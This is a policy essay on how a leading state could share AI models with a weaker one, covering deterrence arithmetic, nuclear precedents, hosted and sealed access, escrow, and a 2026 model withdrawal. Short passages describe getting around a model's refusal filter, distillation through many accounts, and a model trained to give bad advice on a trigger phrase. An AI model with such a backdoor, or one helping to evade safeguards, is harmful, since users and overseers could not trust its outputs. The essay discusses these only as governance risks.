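The leader could also pay the laggard in cash to stay out of the race. The gap then widens with each of the leader's discoveries, and once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so they never make the deal. Payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably a long way off. In some other cases cash works where sharing does not. Still, B may have better reason to trust a promise of regular model updates than one of a yearly cheque, because the updates keep B close enough to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

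### What the model leaves out

The model contains only two states. Nobody can steal the shared discoveries or buy them from the laggard, and the laggard cannot turn to another supplier if the leader cuts it off. The shared knowledge also has no military use, so although the leader loses part of a discovery's benefit by sharing it, the laggard's army cannot use the discovery against the leader.

The model therefore explains why B might stop its own research, which is a programme condition, but has little direct bearing on onward transfer, diversion or theft. Its logic still helps with the first two. A can end the deal over any breach it discovers, so B risks losing all future updates whenever it sells the weights or gives them to its army. This threat works only while B expects further updates worth having, which it won't if A hands over everything on the first day. A should therefore start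 with an older AI model and send newer ones each year, as long as B keeps its promises.

Third parties weaken A's threat to stop sharing. A buyer in C increases what B can earn by breaking its promise, and a rival supplier reduces what B loses if A stops sharing. Theft can also end a deal that both sides kept, if A mistakes the theft for a sale by B.

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a leader that can transfer dual-use technology to a laggard while both countries spend money on arms. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to treating knowledge as an amount that one developer hands to another, since knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it. Two developers could easily disagree about what was shared. One might say that it had shared a training method, while the other's engineers complained that they could not make it work without help.

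People may also respond to a race differently from the players in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers had predicted that the level of risk and each person's attitude to risk would affect these choices, but neither had a clear effect. In later exploratory analyses, unsafe choices depended on a participant's position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. Exploratory results are weak evidence, and a laboratory game is very different from government decision-making. But if the results hold up, A should expect B to be more likely to break its promises when it feels it is falling behind, even if the terms of the deal have not changed.

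### B's ability to start again

A keeps its promise to share because B could resume its own research, but that is also what A fears most. If B dismisses its engineers and sells its chips, A can stop sharing in a few years and B can do nothing about it. But if B keeps its engineers and chips ready, it can start racing A at any time, with A's older discoveries to help it.

Stafford and Trager's model understates this tension because it assumes that a laggard idle for years can resume with the same chance of a discovery as before, whereas a real team would have lost some of its skill. The threat could also weaken if A moves too far ahead. RAND describes how an early lead in artificial general intelligence could compound until rivals could no longer catch up. B would then depend on A's goodwill.

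North Korea shows what can happen when the weaker side keeps the means to break its promise. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two modern power reactors, which a consortium would build. North Korea did not have to dismantle the old plants until the new reactors were nearly complete, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in the country in sealed canisters. This gave the United States a reason to keep delivering. But the new reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. Within months, North Korea restarted the old reactor and began to extract plutonium from the rods.

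Growing chip stocks cause a similar problem even if B's engineers do nothing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both stop advancing their AI while their stocks of computing power keep growing. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After one year of honest compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the visible gap between them has not changed. The leader therefore has less time to detect cheating and respond the longer the pause lasts.

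A and B could ease the tension by agreeing on what B's team may do in the meantime. Engineers who adapt A's model for hospitals, for example, keep much of their skill without moving towards the frontier. Stafford and Trager similarly note that a real agreement might let the laggard do related research that does not come too close to the forbidden technology. A could also limit how fast B adds chips. B should refuse to give up its whole team unless it has other leverage over A.

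### How likely detection has to be

Suppose B would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 40 from A's punishment. Let *p* be the chance that A detects the breach. If A can take the gain back, B keeps it only if A misses the breach, so cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* on average, which is negative when *p* is above 20 percent. If A cannot take the gain back, cheating is worth 10 − 40*p* on average, which is negative only when *p* is above 25 percent.

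Knowledge normally belongs to the second case. The difference is only five percentage points if A always punishes a breach it detects. If B doubts that A will, the difference grows.

| Chance that A punishes a breach it detects | Detection needed if A takes the gain back | Detection needed if B keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent | 50 percent |
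| 25 percent | 50 percent | Even certain detection only makes B indifferent |

A supplier of model weights has to rely on punishment alone to enforce the recipient's promises, whereas a supplier of reactor fuel that is unwilling to punish can at least try to recover the fuel. The recipient's belief about how willing the supplier is to punish therefore matters a great deal.

B's gain from breaking its promise can also change. If war breaks out and using the model against a neighbour becomes worth 50 to B, a penalty of 40 would not deter B, even if detection and punishment were certain. A should therefore expect a promise about military use to be weakest in wartime, when it matters most.

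False alarms reduce deterrence too, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If A punishes every alarm, deterrence depends on the chance of an alarm when B cheats minus the chance when B is honest. With the example's gain and penalty, and no way to recover the gain, this difference must exceed 25 percentage points. A method that flags 60 percent of violations and 10 percent of honest cases is sufficient, since the difference is 50 points. A method that flags 30 percent of violations and 10 percent of honest cases is not, because the difference is only 20 points, even though its detection rate is above 25 percent.

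Gan's model gives a similar figure. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an advance that the other side detects in time is worth 1. A 32 percent chance of timely detection therefore makes cheating worth less, on average, than cooperating. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a supplier that fears a reckless government more than a calculating one would want a much higher chance of detection.

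Achieving those odds takes more monitoring as the follower's catch-up time falls, because inspectors have to find the cheating sooner. In the example, both states are willing to pay for enough monitoring until about 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until about month 32. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Still, it seems true in general that an agreement A can enforce this year may become unenforceable even if neither side breaks it.

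### Pakistan, and a supplier that does not want to punish

American law in the late 1970s barred most aid to countries that imported uranium enrichment technology without accepting full international safeguards. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan under this law because of the enrichment programme A. Q. Khan had helped build. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year waiver of the law, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in military and economic aid and the chance to buy F-16 fighters.

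The United States continued to ask Pakistan for restraint. In 1984 Reagan wrote to Pakistan's leader, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, warning him not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. Zia gave assurances, but American intelligence later concluded that Pakistan had gone further. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred aid unless the President certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and Bush certified this every year through 1989. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify it, and the aid stopped.

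According to Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon that same year. China had supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. American pressure therefore had to compete with China's help, and the United States imposed the full penalty when there was little left to prevent. Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and faced further American sanctions. The United States waived most of them in 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

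American officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's programme, so detection was not the main problem. In the deterrence sum, Pakistan had reason to put the chance of punishment well below 100 percent. Washington's choice was not obviously foolish, because it valued the war against the Soviet Union more than the nuclear condition. But B's government would learn from that choice that an ally can safely break a promise while the supplier needs its help with something else.

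A supplier may also decide not to punish cheating because doing so would hurt the supplier too. In Gan's model, the leader responds to cheating by restarting its own AI development, which is expensive and dangerous. This is still worthwhile in the main example, where the leader recovers 1.2 in benefits and loses 0.8. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from the underlying scenario, the leader would rather let the cheating continue. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A should not threaten B with a response that A's own voters or scientists would consider irrational.

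An automatic penalty can help, but its effect depends on who judges whether there was a breach. The Pressler Amendment stopped aid by default, but the President, who wanted the aid to continue, also judged the evidence. A and B could instead give this decision to a joint panel or a neutral body. B could also deposit money with that body before the transfer, to be returned after some years of compliance or lost after a proven breach. A would then not have to impose a penalty itself at the time. A rich recipient could afford a deposit large enough to matter, but a poor one probably could not, and any recipient would want strong guarantees that the decision would be fair.

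### Suspension, return and sanctions

A's quickest response is to suspend further help. It can stop sending updates, withdraw its engineers and refuse technical support without asking anyone, and can resume if B puts things right. Suspension affects B slowly because B still has a working model, and a rival supplier may replace A's help before B's copy falls far behind.

If B seriously breaches the agreement, A should suspend it rather than end it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows either response to a serious breach of a two-party treaty, but termination normally frees both sides from further obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. B could then argue that it no longer had to keep the weights secret. The agreement should therefore let A suspend its own deliveries while all of B's duties stay in force.

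Requiring return works for equipment but not for knowledge, because hidden copies can survive and engineers cannot unlearn a method. An order to delete the weights still leaves fewer places to steal them from, and any copy that turns up later proves a further breach. It also stops open use in B's hospitals and grid, where many people would notice if it continued. Deletion is therefore more of a punishment than a way to recover the knowledge, and it harms patients rather than the officials or soldiers who broke the rules, so A may be reluctant to order it.

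Sanctions can deprive B of things it values more than updates. A could refuse to sell B chips, restrict its access to cloud computing or bar the responsible company from A's market. Refusing chips is especially suitable because B needs them to run the model at scale and to train successors, though a small team could still use the weights on existing hardware. International law generally requires such countermeasures to be proportionate and to aim at bringing the other state back into compliance. A would do well to agree in advance on a scale of penalties, from the lightest for a late report to the heaviest for a deliberate sale to C. If A's only penalty is to end all cooperation, B may reasonably guess that A will overlook small breaches.

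### North Korea's exit and duties that outlast an agreement

B could also leave the agreement lawfully. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended its decision one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that it had only one day of notice left to serve. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

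The NPT lets any member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the member itself decides whether they have. The treaty has no rule for what happens to nuclear material and skills that a state acquired as a member. Other members never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the UN Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. A government could therefore build a capability under the treaty's protection and leave when ready to use it.

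In 2009 the UN Security Council tried to make it harder for states to escape their obligations by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 1887 affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to insist on the right to take back material and equipment if a customer withdraws. US law already requires safeguards on supplied items to continue after a nuclear cooperation agreement ends. These measures apply to physical items, which can be inspected or returned.

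An AI agreement needs to go further and state that B's duties last as long as the knowledge is useful, no matter who ends the agreement or why. B would still have to refuse onward transfers, keep the weights from its army, guard them and admit inspectors wherever it stores them. As with the consent clause for derived models, these duties could lapse once similar models are freely available. B should ask for something in return, such as security repairs for the model, because otherwise it would have the duties but none of the benefits.

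A duty that survives withdrawal can't stop a government that has decided to break it. North Korea expelled inspectors shortly before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and such a clause would not have kept them there. The duty is useful mostly because a breach would be unlawful even after B left, which would make it easier for A to justify sanctions and give other states a clearer reason to join in. A should also insist on a long notice period and the right to a full inspection before B leaves.

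### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their main historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of the treaty, which would ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons, including some of the superpowers' allies, objected that it would make a two-tier system permanent and give them nothing in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the text. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 obliged members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

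Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. The nuclear powers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

Stafford and Trager report that the historian Dane Swango rejects this account. He argues that the United States had not committed itself in 1968 to helping states that gave up weapons, and that it also shared technology with states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning over the other states, whatever the United States intended. Their reply seems right about the negotiations, but it does not show that the promise kept states from building bombs later. Many of those states also had an ally with nuclear weapons, so they had less need for their own. And the leaders in 1968 already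 had the decisive technology, whereas the leader in the model is still trying to reach it.

### Whether nuclear help restrained its recipients

The best-known statistical studies suggest that nuclear help made recipients more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, including three of the twelve that received such assistance (China, Israel and Pakistan). By a simple count, a quarter of the recipients acquired weapons, compared with about 4 percent of the other countries.

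After allowing for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring weapons in a given year by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without it. Among the 18 countries that actively sought weapons, the increase was 338 percent. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no such help, the increase exceeded 1,200 percent. The result held when he left out each of the three countries in turn.

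These percentages are imprecise because they rest on very few cases. They also provide little evidence about whether conditions on assistance work, because suppliers such as the Soviet Union and France were not asking for restraint. The Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against the United States, and France gave Israel a weapon design. Kroenig's matching also cannot fully account for how badly a government wanted the bomb, and a more determined government would look harder for a supplier.

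The study gives A a better reason to worry about onward transfer. The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. If A trusts B, it also has to trust anyone B may later help.

Ordinary civilian help may also raise the risk that a recipient seeks nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors. Stafford and Trager cite a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that found a similar pattern for the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which is meant to promote peaceful uses. But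 Stafford and Trager also note that in Fuhrmann's data, joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, defends conditional help with case studies of how governments decided to join non-proliferation agreements. Offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states including Indonesia, Japan and Egypt to join the NPT. Stricter supply terms after India's 1974 nuclear test gave hesitant states a practical reason to sign. Gibbons also warns that this influence depends on having the best offer. Egypt now buys nuclear technology from Russia and China and has not accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections.

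*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), published in *International Security* like Fuhrmann's earlier article, takes an opposing view. It accepts that an energy programme increases a country's technical ability, but argues that the programme also makes secret weapons work easier to notice and sanctions more painful, because the country's reactors depend on foreign fuel and parts. In the deterrence sum, help of this kind would raise B's ability to cheat, the chance of detection and the severity of punishment.

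These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Kroenig and Fuhrmann examine what happens to countries that receive help, while Gibbons examines what countries will promise in order to get it. A government can give up weapons to meet a condition for help, and that help can still make weapons easier to build if a later government changes its mind. None of the studies compares the behavior of recipients under strict conditions with that of similar recipients under loose ones, which is what A most needs to know.

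For AI, the evidence supports attaching conditions more strongly than it supports sharing in the hope that this alone will produce restraint. It also gives A a reason to hold back the items closest to a weapon. The weights of a model that can find faults in a foreign grid are more like Kroenig's sensitive assistance than like a research reactor, because B's army could use them almost immediately. Help with reading scans is closer to Fuhrmann's ordinary assistance, which may still carry a risk but gives B years of benefits to lose.

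## Giving access without handing over the knowledge

A could avoid many of these problems by keeping the knowledge and letting B use it. *Structured access* (2022) describes this approach as giving users a tool without enough information to make a modified version of it. In the simplest case, called hosted access, the model stays on A's computers, and B's doctors and engineers send it questions over the internet.

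Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing access to AI systems from sharing the resources to develop them, such as computing power, data and training methods. A has several options between these two. The table orders them by how much B receives and shows how each option affects each promise.

| What B receives | No onward transfer | No military use | Protection from theft | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
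| Hosted access abroad | Unnecessary for weights, still needed for accounts and answers | Needed, but A can check its own logs | B guards only its accounts | A can cut B off and read its questions |
| A data centre in B that A runs | As above | As above | A guards the weights, B the site | B could seize the machines |
| Sealed weights on B's machines | Needed in case B breaks the seal | Needed, and A sees less | B guards the machines | One broken chip could reveal everything |
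| Older or narrower weights | Needed, with less at stake | Needed, with less at stake | Needed, with less at stake | B may restore abilities that A removed |
| Full weights and methods | Needed | Needed | Needed | A cannot take the knowledge back |

### What B can still do with hosted access

With hosted access, B doesn't have the weights, so it doesn't have to protect them, and a contractor in B cannot sell C a copy. He can still sell C a login, so B must control its accounts.

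B's promise about military use is still as necessary. An officer could borrow a hospital's account and ask for faults in a neighbour's grid software, and one good answer might be enough for an attack. But the question would reach A's computers first, so A could refuse it, keep a record and investigate without visiting B. This makes it much easier to check for diversion, though the officer could still hide the purpose by splitting the task into harmless questions or presenting the attack as a repair.

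Hosted access also permits distillation. Suppose B has 200,000 users who each ask 20 questions a day, which makes four million questions daily. If B's government secretly used one account in twenty to collect training data, it would have 16 million answers after 80 days. That is about as many exchanges as Anthropic counted in the three distillation campaigns it reported. A supplier can make this harder. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 model automatically throttled itself when users repeatedly tried to create a "student model" from it. However, a government can spread its questions over the accounts of real doctors and engineers, whose traffic looks normal. The agreement therefore needs its clause on distillation even if A never sends B a file.

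A strong model can also help B's engineers write training code and plan experiments. They might then build their own model sooner, even though they would not receive A's own methods.

The main drawback for B is the loss of privacy. An inspector might occasionally learn which faults B's grid operator has not repaired, but a host can see them in its logs every day.

### A data centre on B's soil

A's company could run the model in a data centre inside B. IFP, an American policy research group, recommends that the United States favour cloud services run by American companies, in the buyer's country or elsewhere, when exporting AI to countries that are not close allies. The operator of a cloud service can check customers' identities, keep basic records of their use and revoke access, whereas a seller of chips loses this control once the chips cross the border.

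With a local centre, B keeps patients' records under its own laws. The centre may also reassure the grid operator, who would no longer depend on a cable to another continent. IFP suggests adding confidential computing to hide customers' data even from the company that runs the machines, but A could then no longer see what B's army was asking.

A's weights would now be in a building that B's police can enter. B would have to promise not to seize the machines, and A could encrypt the stored weights and keep the key at home. A local centre also gives thieves another place to attack. A's company would be responsible for the computers, but it would rely on B for guards, electricity and background checks on local staff.

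A local centre does not give B control over the service. The French council, a government advisory body, warns that hosting computers in France might help the country negotiate with Washington but would not stop the United States from cutting off American services. IFP considers dependence partly an advantage, since cloud services earn recurring revenue and leave Chinese competitors fewer openings, but it also notes that "most countries want American technology, but not American dependency".

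### Weights that B can run but not read

Confidential computing can also protect A's weights from B. B would own and operate the machines, but the weights would be readable only inside the chips.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a different secret key into each chip and issues a certificate by which outsiders can recognise a genuine one. The chip's design is meant to prevent anyone, including its owner, from reading the key.
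2. A encrypts the weights and sends B the encrypted file, which is useless without a decryption key.
3. B starts the machine with software that A and B have both examined. The chip calculates a hash of this software and signs the hash with its secret key.
4. A checks the signature and the hash. If the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version, A sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.
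5. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, which B's administrators cannot read. Questions go in and answers come out.
6. After an agreed period, such as 30 days, the software erases the decryption key, and A repeats the check before sending it again.

If this works, any copy of the encrypted file that B gives C will be useless. B can also keep its questions private, because it controls the cables and can confirm that the approved software sends A only the signed hash.

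That privacy makes military use harder to detect than under hosted access. A could build into the approved software a filter that refuses questions about targets and a counter that limits the number of answers. But B's engineers could test the filter in their own building for months, without A seeing, until they found a way around it.

The hardware is the other weakness, as Scher and Thiergart's doubts about existing chips suggest. An owner can open a chip, probe its connections or measure its power use with no guard there to intervene. If B extracted one chip's secret key, an ordinary computer could pose as that chip, pass A's check and receive the decryption key. B would then have the complete weights, and nothing unusual would appear in A's records. A should therefore keep all three promises in the agreement and seal only weights it could tolerate losing.

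B takes a risk too, because it cannot examine a sealed model. A could have trained the model to give bad advice when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and checking the approved software would not reveal this. B's engineers could only test the model's answers.

### Older models, narrower models and the full package

If A sends B ordinary weights, A can reduce the danger by choosing a weaker model. All three promises are still necessary, but breaking one does less harm.

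An older model is safer to share mainly because others have caught up with it. If anyone can download an equally good model, C gains nothing by stealing B's copy, but B also gains little by receiving it. A useful older model has to be better than the free ones and worse than A's best. The gap between those two may be small, since AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) puts open models only months behind. An older model also keeps any dangerous abilities it had when it was new.

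A narrower model is the better choice for B's hospitals. A model that A trained only on medical scans has no knowledge of grid software for B to misuse. A general model that A trained to refuse questions about grid software is less safe, because B could undo the refusals with further training. It is harder to provide a narrower model for B's grid operator, because the operator and the army both want the ability to find faults in grid software.

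Full weights give B benefits that no form of hosted access can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the benefits of releasing weights to everyone, most of which also apply to a single recipient. Outsiders can examine the model, researchers can experiment with it, companies can adapt it, and the power to develop and govern AI is less concentrated in a few countries and laboratories. If A also shares its methods, B can train a successor. A then depends on B's promises for everything it has shared.

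### INTELSAT, a shared service with selective knowledge

States have shared a service while holding back part of the technology behind it. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded INTELSAT, which built the first global network of communications satellites and eventually had more than 60 members. The United States wanted to extend its influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and its lead in satellites put it in a strong position to set the terms.

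Members used the satellites for telephone calls and television. They owned and ran their own Earth stations, the ground facilities that exchange signals with the satellites, so they had to know how to build and operate these stations. American and British engineers taught this at seminars in such detail that they recommended particular books and shelves to put them on. The operators complained that the lectures left no time for questions about their own stations. As the satellites became more complicated, the training became more interactive. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania also had INTELSAT Earth stations.

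The United States was much more careful with rockets, because the technology that launches a satellite can also launch a nuclear missile. All of INTELSAT's launches between 1965 and 1983 took place in Florida, and American export controls covered important parts of launch sites. Cheap access to the satellites also gave members less reason to pay for their own launchers, though France still did so because it did not want to depend on American launches.

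The 1971 permanent agreement among INTELSAT's members restricted military use of its satellites, but INTELSAT had few means of enforcing this. Any country with better communications could also use them to coordinate its army. For this reason, the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected in 1972 to selling China an Earth station. Governments that wanted military satellites built separate networks.

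INTELSAT's members also gained some control over the service. At first the American company Comsat managed the system and had about 60 percent of the votes. This let the United States block decisions, but major ones also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Negotiations that ended in 1973 cut Comsat's share to 40 percent and began to phase out its role as manager.

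A could copy this division by hosting the model, teaching B's engineers to use it and keeping the weights. But the comparison fails because B can use distillation, training its own model on the answers it receives, whereas nobody could build a rocket from the telephone calls a satellite carried. INTELSAT's restriction on military use was also weak, and a model that finds faults in grids could help an army more than a telephone line could.

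### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) proposes making restrictions on dangerous knowledge part of sharing from the start. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building local capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries in the Global Majority, roughly the world outside the rich West, need to have in place before they can benefit.

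Transferring technology conflicts with preventing its spread for the weights that A is considering, but much less so for small models. A companion post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), recommends shared public infrastructure with efficient basic models, datasets in many languages and open interfaces that countries can adapt for health, farming and education. India's supercomputing centres could host models and train staff from partner countries. For proprietary models, the post points to patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together, as drug companies have done with some medicines.

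These measures would serve B's hospitals well, since a scan-reading model can be small and specialised. They would help its grid operator less. A patent pool gives B permission to use published techniques, but it doesn't provide unpublished ones or the practical knowledge needed to make a technique work. The framework is best suited to knowledge that is valuable in many places but dangerous in only a few of them.

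### The withdrawal of June 2026

The service that B's hospitals and grid rely on would last only as long as A allowed it. In June 2026, the United States showed how suddenly a government can end such a service.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor faults, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

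In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. It then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and dealing with security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

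Foreign governments objected at once. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the withdrawal to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's digital chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

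Business users had similar complaints. The European AI Forum, an industry body, called for an immediate summit and urged Europe to invest in its own AI. But Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards against hacking were too weak.

The withdrawal probably did little practical harm. A week after it began, AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models could do most of the same work, and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. B would be at greater risk if its hospitals and grid operator had built their procedures around one model. Hosting contracts often promise that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about nine hours of interruption a year. Fable's users lost about 18 days, nearly 50 times as much.

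Some observers think Europe misread what happened. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls the episode a hasty response to an alleged security flaw and argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. This is plausible, since American customers lost the models too. But B's doctors need the model to work whatever A's motives are, and an agreement that only forbids coercion would not have helped them in June.

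Access remained unequal after the controls ended. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a supply chain declaration and asked above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but returned without even an informal promise.

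### Guaranteed supply, escrow and joint control

A could answer the objection by guaranteeing supply. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of access, including continuity clauses that keep a service running during a dispute. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to when they will give particular groups access or withdraw it. A company's commitment would not be enough for B, because a government can overrule it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new American models.

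A's government would therefore have to sign the guarantee. It could list the permitted reasons for a suspension, promise 90 days' notice except in an emergency, and agree to disable only the dangerous function in an emergency. For example, if the model's search for software faults caused the alarm, doctors could still use it to read scans. A would lose some bargaining power and freedom to act quickly, but it should keep the right to suspend B for a proven breach, since suspension is its main penalty. B would still have to trust A's promise, so A could deposit money with a neutral body, which would pay B if A cut off the service without a permitted reason.

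With escrow, B relies less on A keeping its promise. Companies that buy important software sometimes have the seller leave a copy of the code with a third party, who releases it if the seller goes bankrupt. A could similarly leave the weights with a neutral body, which would give them to B if A broke its guarantee. But thieves could then attack the neutral body too, which could raise the risk of theft as much as giving the weights to B directly. If the body did release the weights, A would have to rely on all three of B's promises when relations were at their worst. B would also need enough chips to run the model.

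Sealed hardware allows a safer kind of escrow. B would already have the encrypted weights on its own machines, and the neutral body would help control permission to run them. Suppose A, B and the neutral body each hold one digital key, and the machines accept a renewal of that permission signed with any two keys. If A refused to sign without good cause, B and the neutral body could renew the permission without anyone releasing readable weights. A would give up its power to stop the model alone, though the agreement could let it pause the machines for three days while the neutral body considered its case. The scheme depends on the hardware being secure, and both sides would have to trust the neutral body.

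Joint control is the most far-reaching option. Bioni and colleagues propose that like-minded countries develop advanced models together, starting with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. As a member, B would have a vote on who could use the models and for what. A would give up sole control of its most valuable technology, and B would have to contribute money and accept decisions that went against it. Judging by INTELSAT, a leading state would probably give up that control only gradually. A small member might have too few votes to prevent its own suspension, so B should ask for a rule that no single state can cut off another.

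B can also protect itself without A's help, for example by keeping a weaker open model ready for its hospitals and rehearsing the switch to it. Reiners warns that cheap Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible to Europeans who fear a cut-off. A might therefore be better off giving B a guarantee than losing it to a rival supplier. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe build data centres that American companies need, so that a cut-off would hurt both sides. A small country would find it harder to make itself indispensable.

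### Choosing between dependence and conditions

B can either depend on A's hosted service or accept conditions in return for the weights. Hosted access requires fewer promises and inspections, but A can end it within hours. With the full weights, B can keep its hospitals running during a dispute with A, but A will want consent clauses, limits on military use and strict security. A can easily enforce conditions on hosted access because it can cut B off, so any guarantee of continued access that reassures B will weaken A's control.

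Hosted access, like the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model, doesn't keep B close enough to the frontier to resume the race, so A has less reason to keep offering access on good terms. Bioni and colleagues warn that many countries can now choose only between "dependency and autarky" (complete self-reliance).

B can make a different choice for each use. Its hospitals could run a narrow scan-reading model on their own machines under light conditions, since it would be of little use to an army or a thief. For rare and difficult medical questions, they could use A's strongest model through hosted access and wait if it became unavailable. The grid operator needs a stronger model, cannot wait during an emergency, and has good reason to hide its questions from A. Sealed weights with shared control of renewals would suit it best if the hardware were trustworthy. Until then, B might do better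 to use hosted access, with a guarantee from A's government, for routine fault-finding and make sure its engineers can run the grid without the model.

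## American AI technology in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is probably the best real example of a recipient like B, with the United States in A's position and China in C's. It is a rich Gulf state that wants its own AI industry, buys much of its technology from the United States and trades heavily with China. Since 2024 American officials have tried several ways of supplying the UAE, each with different promises. Most of the public conditions concern chips, and very few concern weights or know-how.

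### G42 and its Chinese partners

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi group that builds data centres, runs cloud services and trains AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's promises are hard to separate from the state's.

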